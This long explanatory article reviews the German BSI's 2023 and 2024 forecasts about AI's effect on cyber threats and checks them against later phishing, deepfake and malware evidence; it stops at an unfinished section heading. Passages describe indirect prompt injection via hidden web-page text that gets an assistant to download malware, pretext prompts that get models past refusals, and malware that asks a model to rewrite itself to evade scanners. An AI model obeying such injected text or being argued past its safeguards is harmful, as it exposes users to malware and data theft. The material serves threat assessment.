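# The BSI's 2023 and 2024 assessments of AI's effect on cyber threats, and how they turned out

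## What did the BSI publish about AI and cyber threats, and how firm were its statements?

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, or BSI) is Germany's national cybersecurity agency. It monitors the security of German networks around the clock, handles incidents, and advises companies, public bodies and consumers. It has 1,785 posts at sites in Bonn, Freital and Saarbrücken and had a budget of 237.9 million euros in 2024 (BSI, 2025). Claudia Plattner has been its president since 2023.

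The BSI's annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2023* ("The State of IT Security in Germany"), came out on 2 November 2023 and covers June 2022 through June 2023. Most of it describes past events and is based on counts. The BSI recorded an average of 250,000 new variants of malware (software written to do harm) and 68 new software vulnerabilities a day. A malicious file counts as a new variant if its checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, has not been recorded before, so a small change to an old program produces a new variant. The main threat was still ransomware, malware that locks data so that the attacker can extort the owner.

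The chapter on AI contains no count of attacks that used ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only in November 2022, in the middle of the reporting period. Instead, the BSI described the dangers it could foresee from the state of the technology at its editorial deadline. That is a forecast, even if the agency did not call it one. Its readers have to treat it as one because companies and town halls buy protection, train staff and decide how fast to install updates before the attacks come, and few of them can judge a new technology themselves. They waste money if the agency overrates a danger and are exposed if it underrates one.

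### Three documents in a year

Chapter 6 of the 2023 report, "Große KI-Sprachmodelle", covers large language models in about six pages. These are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text and program code on request. The BSI placed the chapter in the part of the report on threats (*Bedrohungen*). The agency uses this term for dangers that come from the attacker's side and exist regardless of what potential victims do. A *Gefährdung*, a concrete danger to somebody, arises only when a threat meets a vulnerability.

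Little more than one of the six pages covers how attackers would use AI against known kinds of target. There the BSI expected more, and more convincing, phishing (messages or websites that pose as a trusted source to obtain passwords, money or access), faster development of malware, and a lower entry barrier (the skill, time and money needed to carry out an attack). It thought the police might be so busy pursuing less skilled newcomers, who are easier to trace, that they would lack the people to pursue skilled attackers. It also expected that whichever side used the technology first would have the better chances, even with a small lead.

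The second document was a research paper, the BSI's *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024). Version 1.0 is dated 23 April 2024, and the agency announced it a week later. BSI staff looked for AI applications that attackers could already use and judged how these threats might develop in the near future, according to the announcement in Silicon Saxony's *BSI: How AI is changing the cyber threat landscape* (2024). The German technology news site heise online, which had the paper exclusively, describes its contents more fully in *BSI: AI enables "unprecedented quality" for phishing attacks*.

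The BSI saw misuse mainly in social engineering, which means attacking a system by deceiving its users, and in writing malicious code. It also listed narrower uses. Attackers could use AI to map a target's systems, though well-protected networks usually detect this. They could guess passwords with models trained on real leaked databases instead of dictionaries, and get past captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. In some cases attackers had already hidden malware in the parameters of a neural network, which stayed almost as usable as before. There was no AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering) that could break into arbitrary infrastructure by itself, and the BSI thought one unlikely in the near future.

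None of this meant that the agency regarded AI attacks as hypothetical. Four days before the date on the paper, Plattner (2024), in *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, slides for the first conference of Germany's digital ministers, called them "kein Zukunftsthema", not a matter for the future. Plattner's example was a ransomware attack in which AI helps at each stage: it speeds up the writing of code and the analysis of vulnerabilities, tailors the lures, sifts the stolen data and finally guides the victim through paying in cryptocurrency. (In the same month the BSI (2024) also revised a separate paper on generative AI models, but its concern there was the risk that comes with using them.)

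Plattner and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, presented the third document, the BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2024* (2024), on 12 November 2024, as MyBusinessFuture reported. It covers July 2023 to June 2024 and moves language models from the part on threats to chapter 7, under "attack surface" (*Angriffsfläche*). The move may reflect the report's new structure rather than a change in the BSI's view, because the BSI had reorganised the whole report around five criteria: threats, attack surface, *Gefährdungen*, damage and resilience. The following year's edition kept these criteria, and members of parliament listed them in a question about that edition, which the Bundestag printed. The 2023 report had no part on attack surface. It covered software vulnerabilities and language models in consecutive chapters under threats, and the 2024 report moved both.

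The BSI spent less than a page on attackers' misuse of AI models and wrote that the possibilities for misuse resembled those of the previous reporting period. However, far more people now knew and used the models. Chapter 5, on phishing, does not mention AI; the subject comes up only in chapter 7. The BSI was more emphatic about disinformation, warning of its direct effects before elections, and Plattner's foreword counted "AI-boosted" campaigns among the attacks on German democracy.

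### Weaknesses of the AI systems themselves

Both annual chapters give more space to the risks for an organisation that uses a language model. In 2023 the BSI began with the training data. A model trained on code with security holes can reproduce them in the code it writes, and a programmer may put that code into a product unchecked. A model trained on the open internet takes in more and more text written by other models, which makes false reports harder to spot because sources that look independent share the same distortion. Outsiders can also extract training data from a model. People had obtained bomb-making instructions from models by pretending to need them for a cautionary article, and a similar trick can leak a company's internal documents if a model was trained on them.

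Prompt injection uses text to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in a web page where human readers cannot see it. An assistant analyses the page, treats the hidden text as a command and, if it has the necessary access rights, downloads malware onto the user's machine.

The BSI explained why malicious prompts are hard to stop. Developers can check for and prevent an ordinary programming fault such as a stack overflow, in which data exceed the memory set aside for them. But an attacker can word a malicious prompt in many different ways, so a filter would have to judge its meaning rather than its form. A prompt that one system has learned to refuse may still work on another with similar training. In the BSI's view, this made it harder to distinguish a publicly known vulnerability from a zero-day vulnerability,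 a flaw for which no security update exists yet.

A year later the BSI explained in more detail why such faults are hard to fix. The unwanted behaviour comes from the data that describe the model, not from program code, so developers can't simply patch a faulty line. They can train the model further, but one round of this finetuning can undo some of the gains of an earlier one. They can have the system retrieve vetted texts and base its answers on them, which the BSI considered more robust. They can also filter inputs and outputs, though this usually makes the system less useful. None of these measures gives complete protection. The agency saw software acting on a model's output without a human check as something fundamentally new in cybersecurity. For critical uses, it recommended human review and narrow access rights.

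The weaknesses matter to attackers who are already inside a network. An intruder normally works laboriously from one system to the next. In 2023 the BSI suggested that intruders might in future instead find and manipulate a language model with broad knowledge of the company and wide access rights. It repeated the point in 2024 when discussing espionage.

### How the statements are hedged

The BSI stated bluntly that large AI language models make mistakes ("Große KI-Sprachmodelle machen Fehler"). It was more careful about attackers, and its statements about them in the 2023 chapter range from firm expectations to no expectation at all.

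| Wording in the 2023 report | In English | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "zu erwarten" | to be expected | more spam and phishing, with fewer language errors |
| "Erwartet werden muss" | must be expected | faster and better development of attack tools |
| "wahrscheinlich" | probably | language models scale up known threats |
| "dürften" | are likely to | code generation lowers the entry barrier |
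| "vermutlich" | presumably | more people become able to produce malware |
| "möglicherweise" | possibly | intruders find a company's own language model to misuse |
| "nicht vorhersagbar" | not predictable | the balance once attackers and defenders both use AI |

The BSI's hedging words cannot be reliably ranked by strength, because it did not explain whether "dürften" is stronger than "vermutlich" and it gave the same claim different strengths. Early in the chapter considerable scaling effects are "to be expected", and three pages later the models will "probably" cause them. The BSI gave no probability or date for any of its statements about attackers. The closest the 2023 chapter comes to a date is its prediction that "in absehbarer Zeit" (in the foreseeable future) people in an online meeting will no longer be able to be sure whether they are talking to a real person.

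The April 2024 paper gives its timeframe only as "the near future", and the strength of its claim is also uncertain. Heise online quotes the BSI as calling agents that break into systems independently "unlikely", while the wording in the announcement on Silicon Saxony is "highly unlikely". Translation may explain some of the difference, since the heise article first appeared in German.

The 2024 report contains hardly any forecasts about attackers and mainly describes what the BSI saw by mid-2024. It states in the present tense that attackers use language models to write phishing texts, that malware attacks still require extensive expertise, and that it is hard to prove a model was used to write malware.

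The BSI's wording limits how its forecasts can be scored. It gives no probabilities, so readers can't check calibration, which is whether events given an 80 percent chance happen about eight times in ten. It also gives no dates after which a forecast could be said to have failed. Readers can still ask whether the direction was right, how big the change was and whether AI caused it, though the last question is difficult because traces of AI use are so hard to prove. Statements with "possibly" cannot turn out wrong and earn little credit for coming true. The statement on autonomous attacks is the easiest to test because it all but rules something out in the near future, though readers must decide how long that is.

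### The British comparison

The BSI's British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took a different approach in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, between the first and second of the German documents. It covered the next two years and used a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probability. On this scale, which British intelligence analysts share, "almost certain" means 95 percent or more, "unlikely" about 25 to 35 percent and "highly unlikely" about 10 to 20 percent. The two versions of the BSI's statement on autonomous agents would fall in different ranges.

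The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. It broke the effect down in a table of three classes of attacker and five activities. Novices, for instance, would gain significantly in social engineering, from a low base, but not at all in moving through a network once inside. The NCSC also said that more numerous, more complex and more damaging operations would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a weak test because attacks can increase for other reasons, but the German annual chapters contain nothing similar. The British text is also vague in places, since it never quantifies "uplift", its measure of what attackers gain, and gives its forecast period as both "the next two years" and "to 2025".

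The German annual chapters are wider in scope than the NCSC's assessment, which expressly left out threats to AI tools, the subject that takes up most of those chapters. The NCSC had covered the security of AI systems in separate guidelines for developers in November 2023, but did not include the subject in a threat assessment until *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. That assessment kept the vocabulary of the earlier one but had a new end date.

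heise online found the BSI "strikingly less alarmist" than the British, who in its summary had warned of massive problems, with ransomware in particular. That describes the NCSC's press release, which led with a rising global ransomware threat, better than it describes the assessment. In the assessment the NCSC called the effect of AI uneven, expected better defences to offset part of it, and thought that advanced uses would stay with a few well-resourced groups until 2025. The two agencies agreed on a good deal: AI would help most with deception, and sophisticated attacks would go on needing experts.

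The BSI and the NCSC also both assumed that there would be no major AI breakthrough, but the BSI's version was much easier to prove wrong. The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", for which its glossary gives artificial general intelligence as an example. It added that this assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and zero-day attacks. In the BSI's announcement of the April paper, Plattner assumed no significant breakthroughs in AI in the near future, "especially large language models". The agency's tone has since changed. In a later advisory quoted by Silicon Saxony, the BSI wrote that AI was altering attacks "so drastically" that older assumptions about defence were coming under considerable pressure.

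## Did AI make phishing more common and more convincing?

The BSI was more certain about phishing than about most of its other predictions about attackers. It expected more phishing mail with fewer language errors. In section 6.4.1 of its 2023 report, it also predicted more convincing spear phishing, which targets a particular person, and more convincing CEO fraud, in which somebody poses as the boss and orders a payment, because language models can imitate a person's choice of words. It expected forged voices and video to increase the threat. Laypeople could already produce recordings of well-known politicians that matched the timbre of the real voice. The BSI therefore warned that the face on the screen in an online meeting might belong to an attacker or a chatbot's avatar.

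Section 6.2.1 also describes "automated social engineering". A language model can answer a victim's replies, which makes the exchange more believable than a single message. The BSI warned that successful texts could spread faster because no human had to send them.

The BSI repeated these points in stronger terms over the next year. Its April 2024 paper warned that checking a message for spelling mistakes was no longer enough. Two heads of its AI units wrote in the agency's magazine, *Mit Sicherheit* (2024), that criminals were already using AI and could produce convincing, individualised e-mails with it. By November 2024 the BSI was stating as fact that language models were used to write phishing texts.

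These statements make separate claims about the number of messages, their language, how well they fit the recipient, and the imitation of voices and faces. The claim about numbers is ambiguous in the original German. The BSI expected "more spam and phishing mails that contain fewer spelling and grammar mistakes". This can mean that the total number of such mails will grow, or only that the number of well-written ones will. The second reading could be true even if the total fell.

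### Volume

The BSI's figures are a poor test of whether phishing became more common, because its main phishing figures measure different things in different years. For 2023, it reported that extortion mails made up 34 percent of all spam and fraud mails 32 percent. Of the fraud mails, 84 percent were phishing for login data, mostly for bank accounts, so phishing made up about 27 percent of spam. That share would stay the same if criminals sent twice as much of every type of spam.

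MyBusinessFuture's coverage of the 2024 report highlighted that phishers now also posed as streaming services to get account and credit card details. The summary of the BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2025* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, reports more than 800 newly discovered phishing hostnames a day worldwide. A hostname is the address of a server, and any number of messages may link to it, so this figure doesn't measure how many phishing messages were sent.

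The same summary has a longer series, on new malicious websites of all kinds, which shows how much such counts can vary. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, the quarterly figure ranged from 772 to 284,698. Swings of that size probably reflect changes in how the BSI learned of the sites as well as changes in what attackers did. In every month of the 2025 reporting period, the sites' average lifetime was under four hours. An attacker who loses a site needs another, so faster takedowns can increase the number of new sites even if nobody sends more phishing mail.

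Two other German measures fell, though neither counts phishing for passwords. Fewer e-mails carrying malware reached the federal administration in the 2025 reporting period than in the year before, although it had more potential targets. But blocked attempts from federal networks to reach servers with malicious code rose by 23 percent over the same time, to 11,330 a day. In the following year, the number of new malware variants sent by e-mail fell by 20 percent, according to the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). Attackers may have replaced infected attachments with links to fake login pages, in which case phishing could have grown while both measures fell.

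The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that counts phishing sites worldwide, recorded 1,069,681 attacks from April to June 2026, up 10.1 percent on the previous quarter, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Phishing-Volumen steigt im zweiten Quartal 2026 um 10,1 Prozent* (2026). June alone accounted for 425,808 of them. The quarterly total was still about a third below the 1,624,144 attacks counted in the first quarter of 2023, the APWG's record at the time, and 5 percent below the 1,130,393 counted in the second quarter of 2025. The BSI had expected growth, but the number of phishing sites did not rise over those three years, even as language models became far better and far more widely used.

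The share of German consumers who told the BSI they had been victims of cybercrime has not changed much either. It was 27 percent in 2023 and 24 percent in 2024, as MyBusinessFuture reported. In 2026 it was more than one in four, and one in ten had been a victim within the past year, according to Euro Security's *One in ten Germans is a victim of cybercrime* (2026). The question covers all cybercrime, not just phishing, and people forget incidents or never notice them. Part of the movement is probably chance, since the share who have ever been a victim should not fall by three points in a year.

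None of these series can isolate the effect of AI. A list of hostnames records addresses and a mail filter records attachments and links, but neither records who or what wrote the text. Even if the total had doubled, cheap phishing kits or a new supply of stolen addresses could have caused it. The evidence doesn't support the claim that phishing as a whole became more common after 2023, but it doesn't rule out growth in channels that these series cover poorly, such as text messages and chat services.

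### Language and the share of messages written with AI

There is much better evidence for the narrower reading, that more of the phishing would be well written. But published figures for the share of messages written by AI vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

The highest estimates of AI's share of phishing come from broad definitions. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its *Threat Landscape 2025* that AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80 percent of the social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025. ENISA was passing on a figure and had not examined the messages itself. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, had published a similar figure, finding "some use of AI" in 82.6 percent of the phishing mails it analysed between September 2024 and February 2025. That description covers both a criminal who has a chatbot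 correct one sentence and one who has it run the whole campaign. In September 2026, *Zwischen Panikmache und Realität*, an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, put the share of phishing mails worded with the help of AI at about 50 percent and noted that experts disagree about how great the danger is.

Barracuda, an email security company, worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago on a more careful estimate, published in June 2025. They used malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda's filters had caught since February 2022. The researchers treated emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, and trained a detector to distinguish them from later, machine-written ones. By April 2025, the detector classed 51 percent of spam as AI-written, but only 14 percent of business email compromise messages, the category that includes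 CEO fraud.

That gap fits poorly with the BSI's forecast, which singled out CEO fraud as an attack that language models would improve. Criminals seem to have taken up AI first for bulk mail, where a small saving on each message adds up. A fraudster who needs only two short sentences to pose as someone's boss has less to gain. As the BSI expected, the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones. They did not convey more urgency, a long-standing phishing tactic.

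A detector of this kind recognises a style, so it will miss AI-written text that the sender has made less polished, and it can't distinguish a message that a model invented from one that a model only translated. Large mail providers face the same problem. Microsoft inferred that a phishing campaign it blocked in August 2025 had used AI, because its own AI system classed program code hidden in an attachment as too complex and wordy for a person to have written from scratch. That inference is reasonable for one campaign, but the method would fail against attackers who remove such signs from their code.

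Police figures are of little help here. The *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual survey by Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), concentrates on offences against the internet and computer systems and takes some of its numbers from the general crime statistics. Those statistics classify cases by offence, so they don't separate frauds that began with a machine-written message from other frauds.

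The advice in the April 2024 paper has held up best. If language models write even roughly half of unwanted mail, recipients can't treat a lack of mistakes as a sign that a message is genuine.

### Do people fall for it more often?

Only experiments can show whether better grammar leads to more victims. In the first well-known one, in 2023, IBM's security staff sent a phishing mail written by ChatGPT to about 800 employees of a healthcare company and one written by IBM's own specialists to another 800. Eleven percent clicked on the link in ChatGPT's mail, compared with 14 percent for the specialists' mail. However, ChatGPT wrote its mail in five minutes, while the specialists needed about 16 hours.

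Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the effect of personalisation on 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary bulk phishing emails, 12 percent clicked. In the second group, which received tailored messages written by human experts, 54 percent clicked. The click rate was also 54 percent in the third group, for which an AI system searched the internet for information about each person and wrote the message without human help. It was 56 percent in the fourth group, for which a human checked and corrected the AI's work.

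Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* compares a 54 percent success rate for AI-automated phishing with 12 percent for standard attempts, but most of that difference comes from tailoring the message to the recipient. The AI did about as well as experts who tailored their messages by hand, although the study, with 101 participants, was too small to detect a moderate difference between the AI and the experts. AI did make it practical to tailor messages to thousands of recipients, which used to be worthwhile only for a few, and this is close to what the BSI predicted.

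Later results suggest that AI has since become slightly better than humans at writing phishing messages. Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has repeatedly compared an AI system with its own human specialists in simulated attacks on its customers' staff. The AI was 31 percent less effective than the humans in 2023, 10 percent less effective in November 2024 and 24 percent more effective in March 2025. These are relative figures, and only a few percent of recipients fell for either kind of message. Because Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing, it has a commercial interest in the threat appearing serious, but it had the same interest in 2023, when it published a result in favour of the humans. The direction of change is also plausible given how much the models improved.

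In 2025, the news agency Reuters worked with Heiding to test phishing mails written by commercial chatbots on a more vulnerable group, 108 older volunteers in the United States. About 11 percent clicked. No group received human-written mails, so the result is better evidence of how readily the chatbots helped than of whether their mails worked better than a human fraudster's.

The BSI's concern about automated social engineering was that a model could keep a conversation going, which can't be tested with a single e-mail. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) examines the slow building of trust that precedes many investment frauds. In a small blinded trial, participants chatted for a week with a human and with an AI system, and at the end each partner made a harmless request. Forty-six percent complied when the AI asked and 18 percent when the human did. The trial needs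 repeating with more people, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of what the BSI described in section 6.2.1, and its result supports the BSI's assessment.

All these studies measure what AI can do when researchers use it, so they don't show how often criminals use it. Barracuda's figure of 14 percent for business e-mail compromise suggests that most criminals were not using it in early 2025.

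### Imitated voices and faces

The best-known fraud using forged video took place within months of the 2023 report. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video conference with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about 25 million US dollars.

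The Arup case fits the BSI's warning about online meetings, except that the fraudsters used a simpler method. The BSI had expected deepfakes (forged recordings made with AI) that work in real time and can therefore answer questions. According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters who took Arup's money had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, and the figures on the screen gave instructions without really conversing.

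In 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a phone call that seemed to come from the chief executive of its German parent company, recognised the slight German accent, and sent 220,000 euros to an account in Hungary. The insurer Euler Hermes, which covered the loss, believed that the caller had used AI to imitate the voice, and the attribution rests on its account. If the insurer was right, criminals were already using this technique more than three years before ChatGPT, and the BSI was predicting the spread of an existing technique.

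Cases like these show that the fraud is possible and can be very expensive, but not how common it is. A victim who has spoken to a good imitation on the phone usually has no recording to examine afterwards. The BSI predicted only that people would no longer be able to be *sure*. Taken literally, that had come true by early 2024 for anyone who had to approve large payments, but it remains untested for everyday meetings.

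### Did better messages lead to greater losses?

Even if all of this is true, it may not matter much. Phishing was already among the most successful forms of attack when its messages were often badly spelled, so AI has limited room to make it more effective.

Good evidence supports this doubt. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Fewer than 2 percent clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but almost 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. The subject, which an attacker can choose without AI, made a far bigger difference than any that Hoxhunt measured between AI and human authors.

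Some of the phishing that worried the German authorities most in 2026 was equally simple, needing only a short text that read like a service message. *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), a joint warning issued in February by the BSI and the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, describes attackers who messaged their targets on Signal, posed as its support team and claimed that private data were in danger. In one version they asked for the target's security PIN, which would let them take over the account.

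Weak protection also matters more than how well a phishing message is written. Netzwoche's *Phishing ist häufigster Einfallsvektor bei Cybervorfällen* (2026) reports on the Swiss security firm InfoGuard's analysis of about 150 incidents from the first half of 2026. Attackers most often got in through phishing, missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and software vulnerabilities. Without a second proof, a stolen password is often all an intruder needs, however clumsy the message that obtained it.

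Reported losses support the same conclusion, at least for business e-mail compromise, the type of fraud the BSI emphasised most. Companies and individuals in the United States reported losing 2.7 billion dollars to it in 2022, 2.9 billion in 2023 and 2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI. ChatGPT was released near the end of 2022, so the first figure mostly reflects the period before it. Reported losses to investment fraud, however, doubled from 3.3 billion dollars in 2022 to 6.6 billion in 2024. These frauds often depend on weeks of friendly conversation, where the trial by Gressel and colleagues found AI's largest advantage. But criminal groups in South-East Asia had been expanding such frauds with large numbers of human workers, so most of the increase can't be attributed to AI.

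The BSI's concern has shifted away from phishing. In slides for a talk in November 2025, it still listed AI-assisted attacks among future threats, next to attacks on encryption by quantum computers. A year later, in *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), the BSI raised its assessment of the situation from "tense" to "tense to critical", partly because of AI but not because of phishing. The summary mentions phishing only in passing, in a sentence about AI agents that "can do more than compose phishing e-mails", and then discusses the search for vulnerabilities.

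## Did AI speed up malware and let less skilled people attack?

In 2023 the BSI saw no reason why a language model that had learned to write program code from its training data could not also write malware. Developers train their models to refuse criminal requests, but the BSI thought attackers could get around these refusals with the right prompts. It therefore expected attackers to write new malware and alter existing malware faster. Altered malware may get past a virus scanner that detects the original. The BSI also expected attack tools of every kind to improve, from programs that steal passwords to the individual modules of a ransomware attack.

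The BSI also presumed that more people would be able to make malware, because they would need less knowledge of programming and computer systems. Besides extortionists and states, it had in mind disloyal employees, teenagers trying things out and careless security researchers. The BSI thought AI's overall effect could be negative even if AI helped defenders solve many more cases, because such newcomers could tie up the police.

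The April 2024 paper was more specific. Models could write simple malware, but the BSI had found none that could write "advanced, previously unknown malware on its own", as heise online quoted it. Nor could any model apply complicated methods of disguise by itself, and automatic alteration of existing malware was still mainly a subject of research. Yet the press release, which Silicon Saxony reprinted, said generative AI was already lowering the entry barriers for cyberattacks. In its 2024 report, the BSI wrote that malware attacks "in principle" still required extensive expertise. Both statements can be true, since AI could lower the barriers without removing the need for expertise, but the BSI never said how far they had fallen.

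### The daily count of new variants

The BSI's count of new malware variants looks like an obvious test of whether production sped up.

| BSI report | Reporting period | New variants a day (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | June 2020 to May 2021 | 394,000 |
| 2022 | June 2021 to May 2022 | 319,000 |
| 2023 | June 2022 to June 2023 | 250,000 |
| 2024 | July 2023 to June 2024 | 309,000 |
| 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 280,000 |

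The 2025 figure comes from *BSI IT Status Report 2025*, a summary of the BSI's report by the German IT company mgm technology partners. The count was highest before ChatGPT existed. After its release, the count rose by about a quarter and then fell by about 9 percent. The fall the BSI reported for the following year covers only variants sent by e-mail.

The BSI attributed these changes to causes other than AI. It linked the 22 percent fall in the 2023 report to the end of large waves of Emotet, malware that had spread by e-mail through a botnet (a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely). Police in several countries had shut Emotet down in January 2021, but it returned that November. The rise in the BSI's 2024 report came mainly from a 256 percent increase in variants that exploit flaws in 64-bit versions of Windows. Android variants grew by 48 percent. Their number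 had collapsed in June 2022 after police shut down the Flubot botnet, and the BSI took the later growth as a sign that attackers were rebuilding, though the number of variants had not yet returned to its old level.

In the 2023 reporting period alone, the monthly averages ranged from 163,000 to 332,000 a day, so a gradual effect of AI would be very hard to detect.

The larger problem is that the BSI counts checksums, which change with the smallest alteration to a file. Criminals have long used programs that automatically repackage the same malware, sometimes separately for each victim. If one gang repackaged an old program 10,000 times without AI and another used a language model to write a single new program, the BSI would count 10,000 variants from the first gang and one from the second. The data come from malware detected by AV-Test, a German testing institute, and by its customers, so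 better detection can also raise the count. The BSI warned in a note on its method that the figures allow no conclusions about actual attacks.

### Proving that a model wrote the code

Individual cases are more informative if investigators can show that AI was involved. In April 2024, the month of the BSI's paper, the security company Proofpoint described an attack on German organisations by criminals posing as the retailer Metro. One of their scripts had a grammatically correct and very specific comment above each part of the code. Human attackers rarely document their work so neatly, so Proofpoint suspected that a language model had written the script. But it could not rule out that the criminals had copied the script from someone else who had used one.

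This supports the BSI's view that AI use is hard to prove, but investigators have since found better evidence in some cases. AI companies can read what suspicious customers asked their models to do. Some malware contains the prompts it sends to a model, and some developers have left their working files where researchers could find them. All three kinds of evidence are more likely to expose careless attackers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer and cleans up the code afterwards will probably never appear in reports based on such evidence. AI and security companies also choose which cases to publish, and security companies have an interest in making the threat look new.

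### Malware that calls on a language model

Malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs comes closest to the automatic alteration the BSI described. The most widely reported early example was PromptLock. The Slovak security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025 and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning service during testing. PromptLock could choose which files to steal or encrypt and write the necessary code as it ran, but it had no victims.

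Google's threat intelligence team described two further programs in November 2025. One, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to have Google's Gemini model regularly rewrite the program's code so that virus scanners would not recognise it. The BSI had predicted almost exactly this. However, the program was still in development, its self-modification function was switched off, and Google found no sign that it could break into a victim's network.

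Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered the other program in July 2025 in e-mails to government bodies and named it LAMEHUG; Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. Both link it to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The program used an open-weight Chinese model to generate commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

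By mid-2025, the technique was being used in espionage, about 15 months after the BSI had placed automatic alteration mainly in research. The practical benefit was small, because any competent programmer could have written those commands into the program in advance. Relying on an outside model also gave defenders a new way to detect the malware, and the provider could disrupt it by cutting off access. Because only the commands changed and not the file, each copy would keep the same checksum, so the BSI's variant count would not include this kind of variation.

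### Ransomware by beginners, and what experts gained

A Japanese court case is some of the clearest evidence that a beginner could make malware with a chatbot. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court gave a 25-year-old man with no IT training a suspended prison sentence for making a ransomware-like program. He had got the information he needed from several chatbots in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and hoped to extort money. Police knew of no damage from the program.

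In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported a more serious case. A person in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it on criminal forums for 400 to 1,200 dollars. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired the more difficult parts without the model. Because Anthropic could read the conversations, this is unusually strong evidence about the seller's skill, and it fits the BSI's prediction well. The case shows that an unskilled person could make and market ransomware, but not that anyone collected a ransom with it, since Anthropic named no victims.

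FunkSec, a new ransomware group, did attack real organisations. The Israeli security company Check Point reported in January 2025 that FunkSec had listed more than 85 victims in one month, more than any other group. Check Point thought the group's members were inexperienced and had probably used AI to develop their tools. Much of the stolen data they published came from older leaks, so the number of victims is a poor measure of their success. In the summer of 2025 the security company Gen Digital released a free program for recovering files that FunkSec had encrypted.

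More advanced malware came from someone who already knew how to write it. In January 2026 Check Point published an analysis of VoidLink, a large set of tools for spying on Linux servers. The developer's exposed planning files pointed to one experienced person directing an AI coding tool, although VoidLink's quality had first suggested a well-funded team. The AI tool produced about 88,000 lines of code in under a week, while the plan in those files was for three teams to work for 30 weeks. Check Point knew of no infections at the time, but the following month Cisco's security researchers reported that a group had used VoidLink against real targets.

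VoidLink does not quite contradict what the BSI wrote in April 2024, because a skilled human set the goals and the model did not work "on its own". But it shows how much that qualification had come to matter. The BSI correctly expected AI to speed up the production of attack tools, and the largest gain in speed among these cases went to an expert.

Established gangs have also used AI for more ordinary code. In March 2026 IBM's security researchers described Slopoly, a probably AI-written program that kept a ransomware gang connected to a victim's server for more than a week. A comment in the code called the program "polymorphic", meaning that it changes its own form, but it could not do this. IBM considered Slopoly technically unremarkable, but it worked and probably took very little time to make.

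### Are there more attackers?

German police statistics do not show the surge in less skilled attackers that the BSI feared. According to the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, police recorded 333,922 cybercrime cases in 2025, only 0.2 percent more than the year before. Cases in which the offender acted from Germany fell by 4.1 percent to 126,034, continuing a decline that began in 2022. Cases in which the offender was abroad or in an unknown location rose by about 3 percent to 207,888.

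The clearance rate for domestic cases stayed at the previous year's level, 31.4 percent. It should have risen if many unskilled newcomers had joined and were easier to trace. For cases from foreign or unknown locations, the rate was 2 percent. These rates imply that about nine in ten solved cases were domestic, so the police mostly catch the offenders who are easiest to reach, but nothing suggests that AI caused this.

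The figures are only a rough test because they do not record an offender's skill, and most cases are computer fraud, often with stolen payment details, which requires no malware. The BKA also stresses that victims report only a small part of cybercrime and that the fall in domestic cases does not indicate a general decline.

Ransomware reports are closer to the BSI's concern, and they rose by 10 percent to 1,041. AI may have contributed, but the BKA offers another explanation. Only 7 percent of victims said they had paid, down from 9 percent, so gangs have to attack more often and demand more to keep up their income. Two established groups, Akira and SafePay, filled most of the gap left by gangs that had broken up or that police had shut down. If many beginners had been attacking with home-made ransomware, the attacks would probably have been spread across more groups.

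Experiments can measure more directly how much AI helps novices, but few have tested people rather than models. For *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Meta had 62 employees attempt a hacking exercise with and without its Llama 3 model. About half were security experts, and the rest were technically trained but new to hacking. Neither group did significantly better with the model. However, a sample this small could miss a moderate benefit, and the participants had far more technical knowledge than the amateurs the BSI had in mind. The result supports the BSI's 2024 statement that attacks still required expertise, but it is weak evidence about 2026 because AI coding tools have improved greatly since then.

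### Could criminals already rent what they needed?

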